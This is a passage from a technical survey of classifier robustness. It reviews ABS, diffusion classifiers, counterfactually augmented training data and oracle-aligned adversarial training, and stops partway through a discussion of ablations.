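Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built ABS, short for Analysis by Synthesis, to resist norm-bounded attacks. It has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, whose decoder G_c turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of digit c. To classify an image x, ABS searches for the z that best reproduces it under each class, and the score is essentially:

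score of class c = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty for unusual z ]

The search tries 8,000 random values of z for each class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. ABS classified 99.0% of unmodified digits correctly. It kept 80% accuracy under l2 attacks of size 1.5, compared with 35% for an l-infinity adversarially trained network and 8% for an ordinary one. When an attack could change 12 pixels, ABS kept 78% accuracy, compared with 0% for the adversarially trained network and 19% for the ordinary one. A variant, Binary-ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

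Tramèr and colleagues scored both versions on their MNIST images whose label people had changed:

| Altered images | Undefended network agrees with people | ABS | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% |

Each row covers a few dozen images at most, and the l0 gap depends on which undefended network is the baseline. The scores are lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller edit is less likely to change a model's output.

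The score formula helps explain the low l-infinity results. Suppose a 3 needs 30 extra white pixels to become an 8, but an edit can brighten each one only from 0 to 0.3. The squared distance from the edited image to the original 3 is 30 × 0.09, or 2.7. The distance to an 8 with fully white strokes is 30 × 0.49, or 14.7. People see the faint strokes and read an 8, but the image is much closer to a 3, so ABS outputs 3 unless its decoder can draw an equally faint 8. Binary-ABS misses the strokes because it rounds 0.3, and even 0.4, down to black. Both versions did better on the l0 edits, which can change a pixel completely.

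Other evidence from MNIST favours ABS. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted each image until two models confidently classified it as different digits. Thirty people then rated which digits they saw in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test images. Of nine models, ABS predicted the ratings best. Ten ordinary networks, one per digit, did not predict them as well, so having a separate model for each class does not explain ABS's advantage.

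These results are compatible because the two sets of images test different things. The images on which two ordinary networks disagreed were usually meaningless to people, and ABS doesn't detect digits in them because nothing its decoders generate resembles them. The human-labelled set consists of recognisable digits that remain close to an image of another class, which is where pixel distance is least reliable. Golan and colleagues also found that ABS predicted people's ratings of ordinary test digits less well than the discriminative models did. ABS has not scaled to photographs either. Schott and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 54% in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment.

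### Diffusion classifiers under distribution shift

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and it can also take a class label as input. To classify an image, one adds random noise to it, runs the model with each label, and chooses the label that gives the lowest average error in predicting the noise. This error is a proxy for −log p(x|y), which is too hard to compute exactly.

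In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested generative classifiers on four image datasets. For a fifth dataset, of online comments, they used a language model that predicts the comment word by word after a class marker. The classifier picks the class whose marker makes the comment most probable.

Li and colleagues compared these models with ordinary cross-entropy training and with three methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading clues. Two of these, LfF and JTT, use a first network to find difficult examples and train a second network to focus on them. The third, DFR, rebalances the training data, which in this comparison was done only by class. They trained all the classifiers from random weights and tuned them without any information about the shift. In the table, "shifted" accuracy means accuracy on data from a new hospital for Camelyon17,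 on the worst-classified region in a later period for the satellite images, and on the worst-classified group for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Data like the training set: cross-entropy → generative | Shifted: cross-entropy | Shifted: best discriminative method | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% → 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 92.4% → 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
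| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 95.2% → 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, satellite images | 51.1% → 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 90.6% → 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five shifts, but its lead varied. On CelebA it beat simple rebalancing by half a point, and spectral decoupling did about as well when Puli and colleagues tuned it without group labels. On CivilComments it lost almost 11 points on ordinary data. The large gain on Waterbirds depended partly on a pretrained encoder that compresses the images. With simple linear compression instead, its worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still almost twice that of any discriminative method.

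These experiments measure accuracy when a clue becomes unreliable. They do not include images edited to change their labels, so they do not measure how often classifiers make invariance errors.

### Why the generative loss helped

Li and colleagues measured the training gradients on CivilComments. The discriminative model's gradient on examples that fit the misleading pattern soon vanished, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. The generative model's gradient on those examples persisted, because the model can always fit a comment's text a little better.

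A comparison of three losses, using the same architecture at the same size, ruled out the simpler explanation that predicting text just teaches a network better features. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% when the network predicted only the class, 35.4% when it predicted both the text and the class, and 61.4% when it predicted the text from the class. The number of parameters does not explain the image results either. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

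A toy problem shows which features the generative approach favours. The true feature is normally distributed around +1 or −1, depending on the class. A misleading feature matches the class 90% of the time, and 1,024 others are noise. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a normal distribution to each class. If the features are independent within each class, the generative classifier weights each one by:

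weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

When the true feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, its weight is 2/0.0225, or 89. If the misleading feature takes the values ±1, its weight is 1.6/0.36, or 4.4, so it has little effect. When the true feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the misleading feature outweighs it in about 37% of the examples where the two conflict. In the experiments, the generative classifier was better in the first case, while logistic regression was better in the second, on both ordinary and shifted data.

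The generative classifier thus gives the most weight to the features that vary least within a class, whether or not people consider them relevant. This suggests it would do poorly on shiftMNIST, where the one-pixel code never varies within a class and so would get unlimited weight under this formula. Li and colleagues did not test a planted clue that always matches the class.

### Computing cost

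Each diffusion model took about three days to train on one A6000 graphics card. Classification is the larger obstacle because one image requires 200 passes through the network (100 noise samples for each of two classes), compared with one for an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation "impractically high".

The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of classes. *BiGain* (2026) reduces it with an existing adaptive method, which runs a few trials for every class, drops the classes with the highest average error and runs the remaining trials on the rest. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image in successive steps.

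### A closer test of missed changes

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, came closer to testing for invariance errors. They used Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, to choose between a correct caption for an image of several objects and a caption that named one object wrongly. They compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative image–text model with the same text encoder.

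When the wrong caption misdescribed the largest object, the diffusion classifier chose correctly 95.3% of the time and OpenCLIP 99.7%. When it misdescribed a smaller object, accuracy fell to 58.5% and 76.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The diffusion classifier adds up its error over the whole image, so a large object that both captions describe correctly can outweigh the small object on which they differ. This is the same swamping problem in a modern model. The test changes the caption, not the image, so mistakes on it are not strictly invariance errors. But a classifier that barely distinguishes the two captions would probably also miss an image edit that swapped the small object.

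Changing the background's texture in photographs from 20 classes also lowered accuracy, from 91.4% to 72.4% for the diffusion classifier and from 97.5% to 90.1% for OpenCLIP. The added errors are sensitivity errors, since the object stayed the same. Results were good on Waterbirds, by contrast, where the model was trained on the task and saw some birds on the unusual background.

The diffusion classifier did better than OpenCLIP at linking properties to the right object. When shown two fruits in their natural colours, it gave one fruit the other's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues state that it also identified the correct property more often in every category they tested, but their figures support this in only five of seven. For materials and textures, it was right 7.9% of the time, while OpenCLIP was right 25.9% of the time.

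## Training on examples edited so that the true label changes

Changing the training data is a more direct remedy than using a generative classifier. For example, someone edits an 8 into a 3, labels the result 3, and trains the network on both images. A network that ignores the edited strokes gets one of the two wrong, which raises its loss. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with handwritten digits and on a larger scale with text. It usually reduces mistakes on edits like those in the training set, but often does little for other kinds of edit.

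### A feature that predicts the label only in clean data

A classifier can resist perturbations large enough to change the true label and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with a toy problem. The true label z is +1 or −1, and each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2, so the sign of x₁ is the true label
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are noisy, each with mean z/√d and variance k

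The constant k describes how messy the data are. In the real world k might be 100, and x₂ then matches the label 50.5% of the time. Dataset creators tend to remove odd inputs, which corresponds to lowering k to just above 1 in the toy problem. At k = 1.02, x₂ matches the label 99.0% of the time, so cleaning the data has made a nearly useless feature highly predictive.

The feature x₂ is also harder to change than x₁. A perturbation of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, whereas flipping x₂ takes more than 1. Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.99. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps its 99% accuracy if the original labels still count as correct, as they do in adversarial training. But its accuracy against the oracle's labels is 0%, because the attacker can flip x₁ and leave x₂ alone. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ "overly robust".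 Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels above half brightness, which predicts an 8 fairly well in that dataset and survives l-infinity perturbations of 0.4.

They also claim that the most accurate classifier on the clean data is vulnerable to tiny perturbations spread over x₃ to x_{d+2}. This doesn't follow from the toy problem as they define it, because x₁ gives the true label exactly and the few labelling errors they add are random. The best classifier therefore needs no other feature. This doesn't affect the argument about x₂.

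Each edited example is a training input with x₁ flipped, everything else unchanged and the new label attached. Because x₂ still indicates the old label, it disagrees with the new one 99% of the time. The next table gives the accuracy of two simple classifiers under attack, scored with the training labels and ignoring labelling errors.

| Edited share of the training data | Reads x₁, radius 0.4 | Reads x₂, radius 0.4 | Reads x₁, radius 0.99 | Reads x₂, radius 0.99 |
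|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 100% | 89% | 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

At a radius of 0.4, the edited examples increase the advantage of x₁ from one point to fifty. At 0.99, they make x₂ useless, but the attacker can still flip x₁, so there is no good classifier for adversarial training to find. Label-changing examples remove the overly robust solution, but the correct solution is available only if the radius is small enough.

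Tramèr and colleagues propose a related remedy: randomising the features that should not matter. Randomising x₂ has the effect on x₂ shown in the last row of the table. This requires knowing in advance which features are irrelevant.

### Rotated and shifted digits

Small rotations and shifts rarely change which handwritten digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attack that first rotates and shifts the image, then adds an l-infinity perturbation of up to ε. For each training image, the attack tried ten random rotations and shifts, took 40 gradient steps from each, and kept the most damaging result.

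Rotated and shifted training images keep their original labels, but they can still expose excessive invariance. The program that generated the human-labelled MNIST set edits a test image by moving it towards a rotated and shifted image of another digit. If the training data include such rotated and shifted images, an 8 and a realigned 3 may lie within ε of each other. A network then cannot give the whole ε-ball around the 8 one label without misclassifying the 3.

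The networks became less robust to the combined attack as ε grew. For ε of 0.25 or more, training converged only when the researchers started at 0.2 and raised ε in steps. On edits of size 0.4 that had changed the human label, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained on perturbations alone, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network. This fits the toy problem, where better data cannot make up for a radius that reaches past the true class boundary.

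### Training on 500 label-changing digits

Rauter and colleagues trained on images in which the digit itself may have changed. They began with two versions of a small convolutional network, one trained on ordinary MNIST and the other also trained adversarially at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. They used the program of Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 edited images and compared two sets of labels for them: the algorithm's label, which was the label of the image the program started from, and the human label, which was the digit that ten people chose most often.

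The networks were tested on 100 images that people had edited by hand, and an output counted as correct if it matched the human label. The networks were also tested on 100 ordinary test images attacked with perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Under perturbation attack | Label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
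| Standard, then edited images with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited images with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then edited images with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited images with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then perturbed and edited images together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the algorithm's labels greatly reduced accuracy. The algorithm keeps each image's starting label, which is wrong whenever the edit changes the digit, so training on it teaches the network to make invariance errors. This explains some of the fall in accuracy to 26–28% on label-changing images. It doesn't fully explain why one network's accuracy fell to 7.9% on ordinary digits, which is worse than guessing, because many of the algorithm's edits fail to change the digit and leave the starting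 label correct.

Training on human labels avoided the collapse but did not help the standard network, whose accuracy on label-changing images fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. The adversarially trained network improved from 57.9% to 67.0% on these images, but its accuracy under perturbation attack fell from 88.9% to 52.1% after the second stage of training, which contained no perturbed images.

Simultaneous training worked better. Each step used 1,000 freshly perturbed images and all 500 human-labeled edited images. Compared with adversarial training alone, it gained 13.1 points on label-changing images and lost 9.9 points under perturbation attack. No form of training on edited images beat the standard network's 80.0% on label-changing images, so the edited images recovered only part of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost there.

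The effect may be weak for several reasons. The 500 edited images are few compared with the 60,000 in the ordinary training set, and many of them may not show a new digit. The hand-made test edits may also differ from the program's edits. Finally, simultaneous training still teaches the classifier to keep the old label everywhere within 0.3 of each image, which contradicts the new label of any edited image within that distance.

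The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 steps, the simultaneously trained network reached 87% under perturbation attack and 76% on label-changing images. It was then nearly as robust to perturbations as the adversarially trained network and 18 points better on label-changing images. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early to take advantage of these fluctuations. But the 923-step figures are probably too favourable unless someone chooses the stopping point on one set of images and measures the result on another.

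### When simultaneous training is worth its cost

Which network is best depends on the attacks it will face. Rauter and colleagues assume that every input is attacked and write ψ for the share of attacks that change the label. A network's combined accuracy is then ψ times its accuracy on label-changing images plus (1 − ψ) times its accuracy under perturbation attack:

standard: 0.800ψ

adversarial: 0.579ψ + 0.889(1 − ψ) = 0.889 − 0.310ψ

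simultaneous: 0.710ψ + 0.790(1 − ψ) = 0.790 − 0.080ψ

The adversarial and simultaneous networks are equally accurate when 0.099 = 0.230ψ, which gives ψ = 0.430. The simultaneous and standard networks are equally accurate when 0.790 = 0.880ψ, which gives ψ = 0.898. The simultaneous network is therefore the most accurate of the three when between 43% and 90% of attacks change the label. Its lead is largest at about 80%, where it classifies 72.6% of attacked inputs correctly and the other two each classify about 64.1% correctly.

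These break-even points are less precise than they look. With 100 test images, a measured accuracy of 71% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a margin of about 13. The gain of 13.1 points over adversarial training is about equal to that margin, and the 9-point shortfall against the standard network could be chance. An image-by-image comparison would be more precise, since the networks saw the same label-changing images, but Rauter and colleagues report only totals. If the simultaneous network's true accuracy under perturbation attack were 85% or 73% instead of 79%, the first break-even point would move to 0.23 or 0.55. Some of the published percentages, such as 57.9%, can't come from exactly 100 images, so the underlying counts are unclear.

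### Edited film reviews and sentence pairs

Far more label-changing examples exist for text, because people can rewrite a sentence quickly. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit texts so that a given new label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Researchers now call datasets that combine the original texts with such edits "counterfactually augmented data".

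One of their two tasks was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raise the rating from 3 to 8. The researchers read every edited review themselves and rejected about 2%. This left 2,440 pairs, with 1,707 used for training and 488 for testing.

The other task was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The examples came from SNLI, a large dataset based on image captions. Workers edited the premise and the hypothesis separately to fit each of the two other labels, so every original pair had four edited versions. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 9% of the data failed these checks.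 Each edit took four to five minutes, and the whole collection cost $10,778.

The table shows accuracy on the film reviews for two classifiers, each trained on about 3,400 reviews. The SVM is a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts, and BERT is a neural network pretrained on a large body of text.

| Classifier and training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
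| SVM, all original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| SVM, half original and half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, all original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, half original and half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With only two labels, a classifier that is right on the original and wrong on the edited version has given both the same label even though the true label changed. This is an invariance error, and the accuracies set limits on how often it happened. Trained on originals alone, the SVM was wrong on 45.7% of edited reviews and 14.9% of originals. At least 30.8% of pairs were therefore invariance errors, even if every mistake on an original was matched by a mistake on its edited version. After training on edited reviews, the SVM was wrong on 12.7% of them, so at most 12.7% of pairs were invariance errors. By the same reasoning, BERT's rate was between 4.1% and 13.9% before training on edited reviews and at most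 4.9% after. Accuracy on original reviews fell by less than two points.

The same workers, following the same instructions, made both the training and test edits, so the result may be inflated. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a classifier might recognise edited texts and treat them differently. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But training on edited reviews also raised BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

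On sentence pairs, the gain depended on which sentence the workers had edited:

| BERT's training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 original and 6,600 edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Edited premises are hard because the hypothesis in an SNLI pair is often enough to predict the label. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right on 69.0% of original pairs but only 15.4% of pairs with an edited premise, because its output cannot change when only the premise does. In the augmented data, each original hypothesis appears with all three labels, so a network must use the premise to predict the right one. That helps explain why training on 8,300 augmented pairs gave higher accuracy on edited premises than training on 500,000 ordinary pairs. Training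 on the large ordinary dataset gave higher accuracy on edited hypotheses.

### The dispute over wider benefits

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether the same sentence pairs improve a classifier more generally. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They then tested each model on MNLI, which poses the same task with text from ten other sources. Training on the augmented pairs gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Since editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, they saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

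They suggest that lower variety may be the reason. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences and the augmented pairs only 42,500, since an edited sentence repeats most of its original.

On one test, training on the augmented pairs even gave worse results than training on either of the other sets. This test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the true label, but it contains "not", which classifiers associate with contradiction. At least some of the extra mistakes are sensitivity errors, so training the classifier to notice changes that alter the label may have made it react more strongly to an irrelevant change.

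The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues found fewer mistakes on held-out edits from the same collection. Huang and colleagues tested accuracy on new kinds of text and, except on the diagnostic sets, did not measure how often a classifier misses a change in meaning.

### Why narrow edits teach narrow features

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one example, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Every other word now appears with both labels, so a simple word-based classifier trained on these two examples gives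 weight only to the verbs. The classifier then misses a change from "two children" to "three children", although ordinary training data might have taught it to notice numbers.

A linear model makes the argument exact. Each input has genuine features, whose relation to the label never changes, and misleading features, whose relation to the label may change at test time. An edit flips the label and moves some or all of the genuine features to their typical values for the other class. If it moves all of them, the misleading features no longer predict the label in the combined original and edited data, and training gives them zero weight. If it moves only some, the unmoved genuine features are indistinguishable from misleading ones in that data, so they also get zero weight.

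Suppose the genuine and the misleading features have equally strong signals, each with a squared length of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the edits cover a share m of the genuine features' squared signal. Measure the error as the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, on data where the misleading features no longer relate to the label. With unlimited data, the model's equations give:

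error without edits = 1/6

error with edits = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The edits increase the error when m is below ½. The error is 0.17 without edits, 0.30 at m = ¼, and 0.07 at m = ¾. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, but with either threshold, edits that cover too little of the genuine signal lead to more error than using no edits.

To test this on real text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each edited training set had 700 originals and an edited version of each, and the comparison set had a similar number of ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

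| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by more than four points but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, transferred best. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose, which also supports their explanation.

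Training on narrow edits did not always reduce accuracy. In BoolQ, where a classifier answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on every other type of edit tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, and the ordinary examples may have kept the classifier using the other features.

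The benefit also seems to shrink as classifiers improve. Augmented SNLI data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that a better-pretrained model already picks up most of the features it would learn from the edits. They also found that hypotheses with a word like "not" were contradictions even more often in the augmented data than in ordinary SNLI, which likely explains the trouble with negation. On MNLI pairs that break this pattern, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

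One response is to make larger and more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than minimal edits written by people did. *PairCFR* (2024) and *SALAD* (2025) instead keep the pairs and change the training so that the network directly compares texts with different labels.

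### Edits by current models, and who checks the labels

Language models can now write such edits easily, so the main difficulty is establishing the new label. Many methods of generating "counterfactuals" aim to change a classifier's output, but training against invariance errors requires edits that change the true label. For example, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) makes small, realistic edits to images until a model's prediction flips. Such edits help to explain the model's decision, but the flip doesn't show that a person would label the image differently.

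*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to edit a text and a BERT classifier to check the result. If BERT's output has not changed, the language model tries again with feedback. If an edit turns a positive review negative but BERT still outputs "positive", BERT has made an invariance error, and the edit would make an ideal training example. The method instead treats it as a failed edit and rewrites it.

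Training on the generated edits still helped with film reviews, raising accuracy on human-edited reviews from 50.1% to between 71.1% and 90.9%, depending on the kind of feedback. Training on human edits raised it to 91.3%. On SNLI pairs with edited premises, human edits raised accuracy from 33.4% to 50.9%, while the generated edits left it between 27.0% and 33.0%. These comparisons have weak baselines, since the classifier trained without edits was right on only 40.9% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding edits also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the gain on reviews.

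Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for phrases in SNLI hypotheses that reveal the label, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then edited the premises so that the correct label for the same hypotheses changed. To verify the new labels, Román Jaimes kept only edits that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted, and also checked the test set by hand.

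He used 14,631 of these edits to fine-tune a small classifier already trained on SNLI. The share of 468 test pairs that it classified correctly in both versions rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. An invariance error requires a mistake on the edited version, so at most 19.0% of pairs can still be invariance errors, down from 36.5%. Fine-tuning on the edits alone lowered accuracy on the original SNLI test from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs at each pass kept it at 88.4%, with the same gain on edited pairs. As with the digits, training on both kinds of example together worked better than training on them in turn. However, the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would detect other kinds of change.

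Language models are imperfect judges of such edits. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label edits that five language models had written using two methods. These people judged that the label had changed in every sampled sentence pair, but in only 42% to 73% of film-review sentences, depending on the model and method. Model judges underestimated the rate for the sentence pairs and usually overestimated it for the reviews. Even the best judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the researchers concluded that people still need to be involved. The judges that tended to come closest were from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the task. By that standard, Gemini was a better choice than GPT-5-mini for checking GPT-5-mini's edits. But in *UNMASK* (2026), a Gemini Flash model used to check labels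 agreed with human annotations on only 81.6% of 1,350 sentence pairs.

The effect of wrong labels seems to vary. For *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), a set of generated image–caption pairs, training only on the pairs that human annotators had matched correctly made little difference to how well the model matched other images with captions. In Rauter and colleagues' experiments, replacing the algorithm's labels with human ones on the same kind of edited digits changed the standard network's score on label-changing images by 52 points.

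## Adversarial training that exempts label-changing perturbations

Training on edited images supplies the right label for each edit, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the classifier to predict the original label throughout the ball around each image, even where people would see another class. Several researchers have therefore changed adversarial training to relax this requirement where the true label may have changed.

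One MNIST network has a mathematical proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or more when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 images that they had edited automatically with changes of that size. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on 63%, roughly the share whose label the edits had not changed. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label, even where people see another digit.

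### The cost of a larger radius on photographs

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, studied the same conflict on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 16/255, twice the usual radius. They treat perturbations of 8/255 as invisible, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found many images that no longer fitted their labels after attacks of that size. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged and others partly resemble another class. In one example, a frog image is perturbed to look partly like a deer, but training still pushes the model to output "frog".

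The table shows how doubling the training radius affected four existing methods. PGD training is the standard form of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs for the original and perturbed images, AWP also perturbs the network's weights, and FAT stops each attack early.

| Method | Accuracy on unmodified images, trained at 8/255 → 16/255 | Accuracy under a 16/255 attack, trained at 8/255 → 16/255 |
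|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.12% → 64.93% | 15.77% → 26.73% |
| FAT | 84.36% → 75.27% | 15.18% → 22.93% |
| TRADES | 80.53% → 75.30% | 19.27% → 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% → 71.63% | 19.66% → 15.92% |

All four lost accuracy on unmodified images, and PGD training lost 16 points. TRADES and AWP also became less robust at the radius used in training. Conflicting labels are therefore probably only part of the problem, and large perturbations may also make training harder.

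### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues set three goals for training at a perturbation radius where some perturbations change the label. The network should keep its output when the label stays the same and follow the new label when it changes. For images that people can't label, any output is acceptable. Nobody can label every perturbed image during training, so their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, constructs perturbations that are likely either to preserve the label or to change it.

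The radius grows during training. On CIFAR-10, it stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of the 110 epochs, then rises steadily, passing 8/255 at the halfway point and reaching 16/255 at the end. Until it reaches 12/255, the method treats every perturbation as label-preserving and minimises:

cross-entropy on the original image + β · KL(output on the perturbed image ‖ output on the original image)

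KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The weight β starts at 1.5 and rises to 3 in the last quarter of training, when the method alternates between two kinds of training step.

One kind uses perturbations meant to preserve the label. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises:

cross-entropy on x + δ with label y − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

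LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce in a neural network. Subtracting it steers the attack away from perturbations that alter what the image seems to show. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the last quarter. As before, the loss then penalizes differences between the outputs for the perturbed and original images.

LPIPS usually uses a standard network, AlexNet, but that version did not separate label-preserving from label-changing perturbations. LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network did, so the method uses a running average of the weights of the network being trained. However, no person labelled the images in this comparison. Addepalli and colleagues assumed that attacks on an adversarially trained network change the label and that attacks on an ordinary network preserve it.

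The other kind of step uses perturbations likely to change the label. At large radii, attacks on robust networks tend to make an image look like another class. The method therefore runs an attack without the perceptual term, at a radius of at least 16/255, to get a large perturbation Δ. It clips Δ to the current radius to get δ, and trains the output on x + δ towards a mixed target:

target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + Δ)

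Here f gives the network's class probabilities. According to the training details, the weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter, but the main text describes it as increasing.

### The mixed target with two classes

Suppose the only classes are frog and deer. The network gives the original photograph a 90% probability of frog, and the strongly perturbed version 20%. With α at 0.8, the target probability of frog for the moderately perturbed image is:

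0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Without the mixing, the target would be 0.9. If the network gives the moderately perturbed image a 70% probability of frog, its KL penalty is 0.154 against that target and 0.009 against the mixed one, so mixing lets the network become less certain with almost no penalty.

But the target still favours frog, and would give it a probability of 0.72 even if the network were certain that the strongly perturbed image showed a deer. The target favours the original class whenever the network gives that class a probability above 62.5% on the original image, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. For confidently classified images, the exemption is therefore only partial, since the method lowers the target probability of the old label but never trains the network to output the new one.

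### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with AWP, the strongest earlier method, trained at the usual 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, both methods used the same extra data augmentation. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. Square and RayS search for perturbations without gradients, and Addepalli and colleagues chose them for 16/255 because their perturbations tend to preserve the label.

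| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| CIFAR-10, oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 59.88% | 25.52% | 11.85% |
| CIFAR-100, oracle-aligned | 60.27% | 26.00% | 13.48% |

The gains are one or two points on the small network used here. On a larger network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 16/255 attacks rose from 30.87% to 35.31%, and accuracy on unmodified images did not fall. Training took about as long as with AWP.

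To find out which parts of the method mattered, Addepalli and colleagues removed them in turn:

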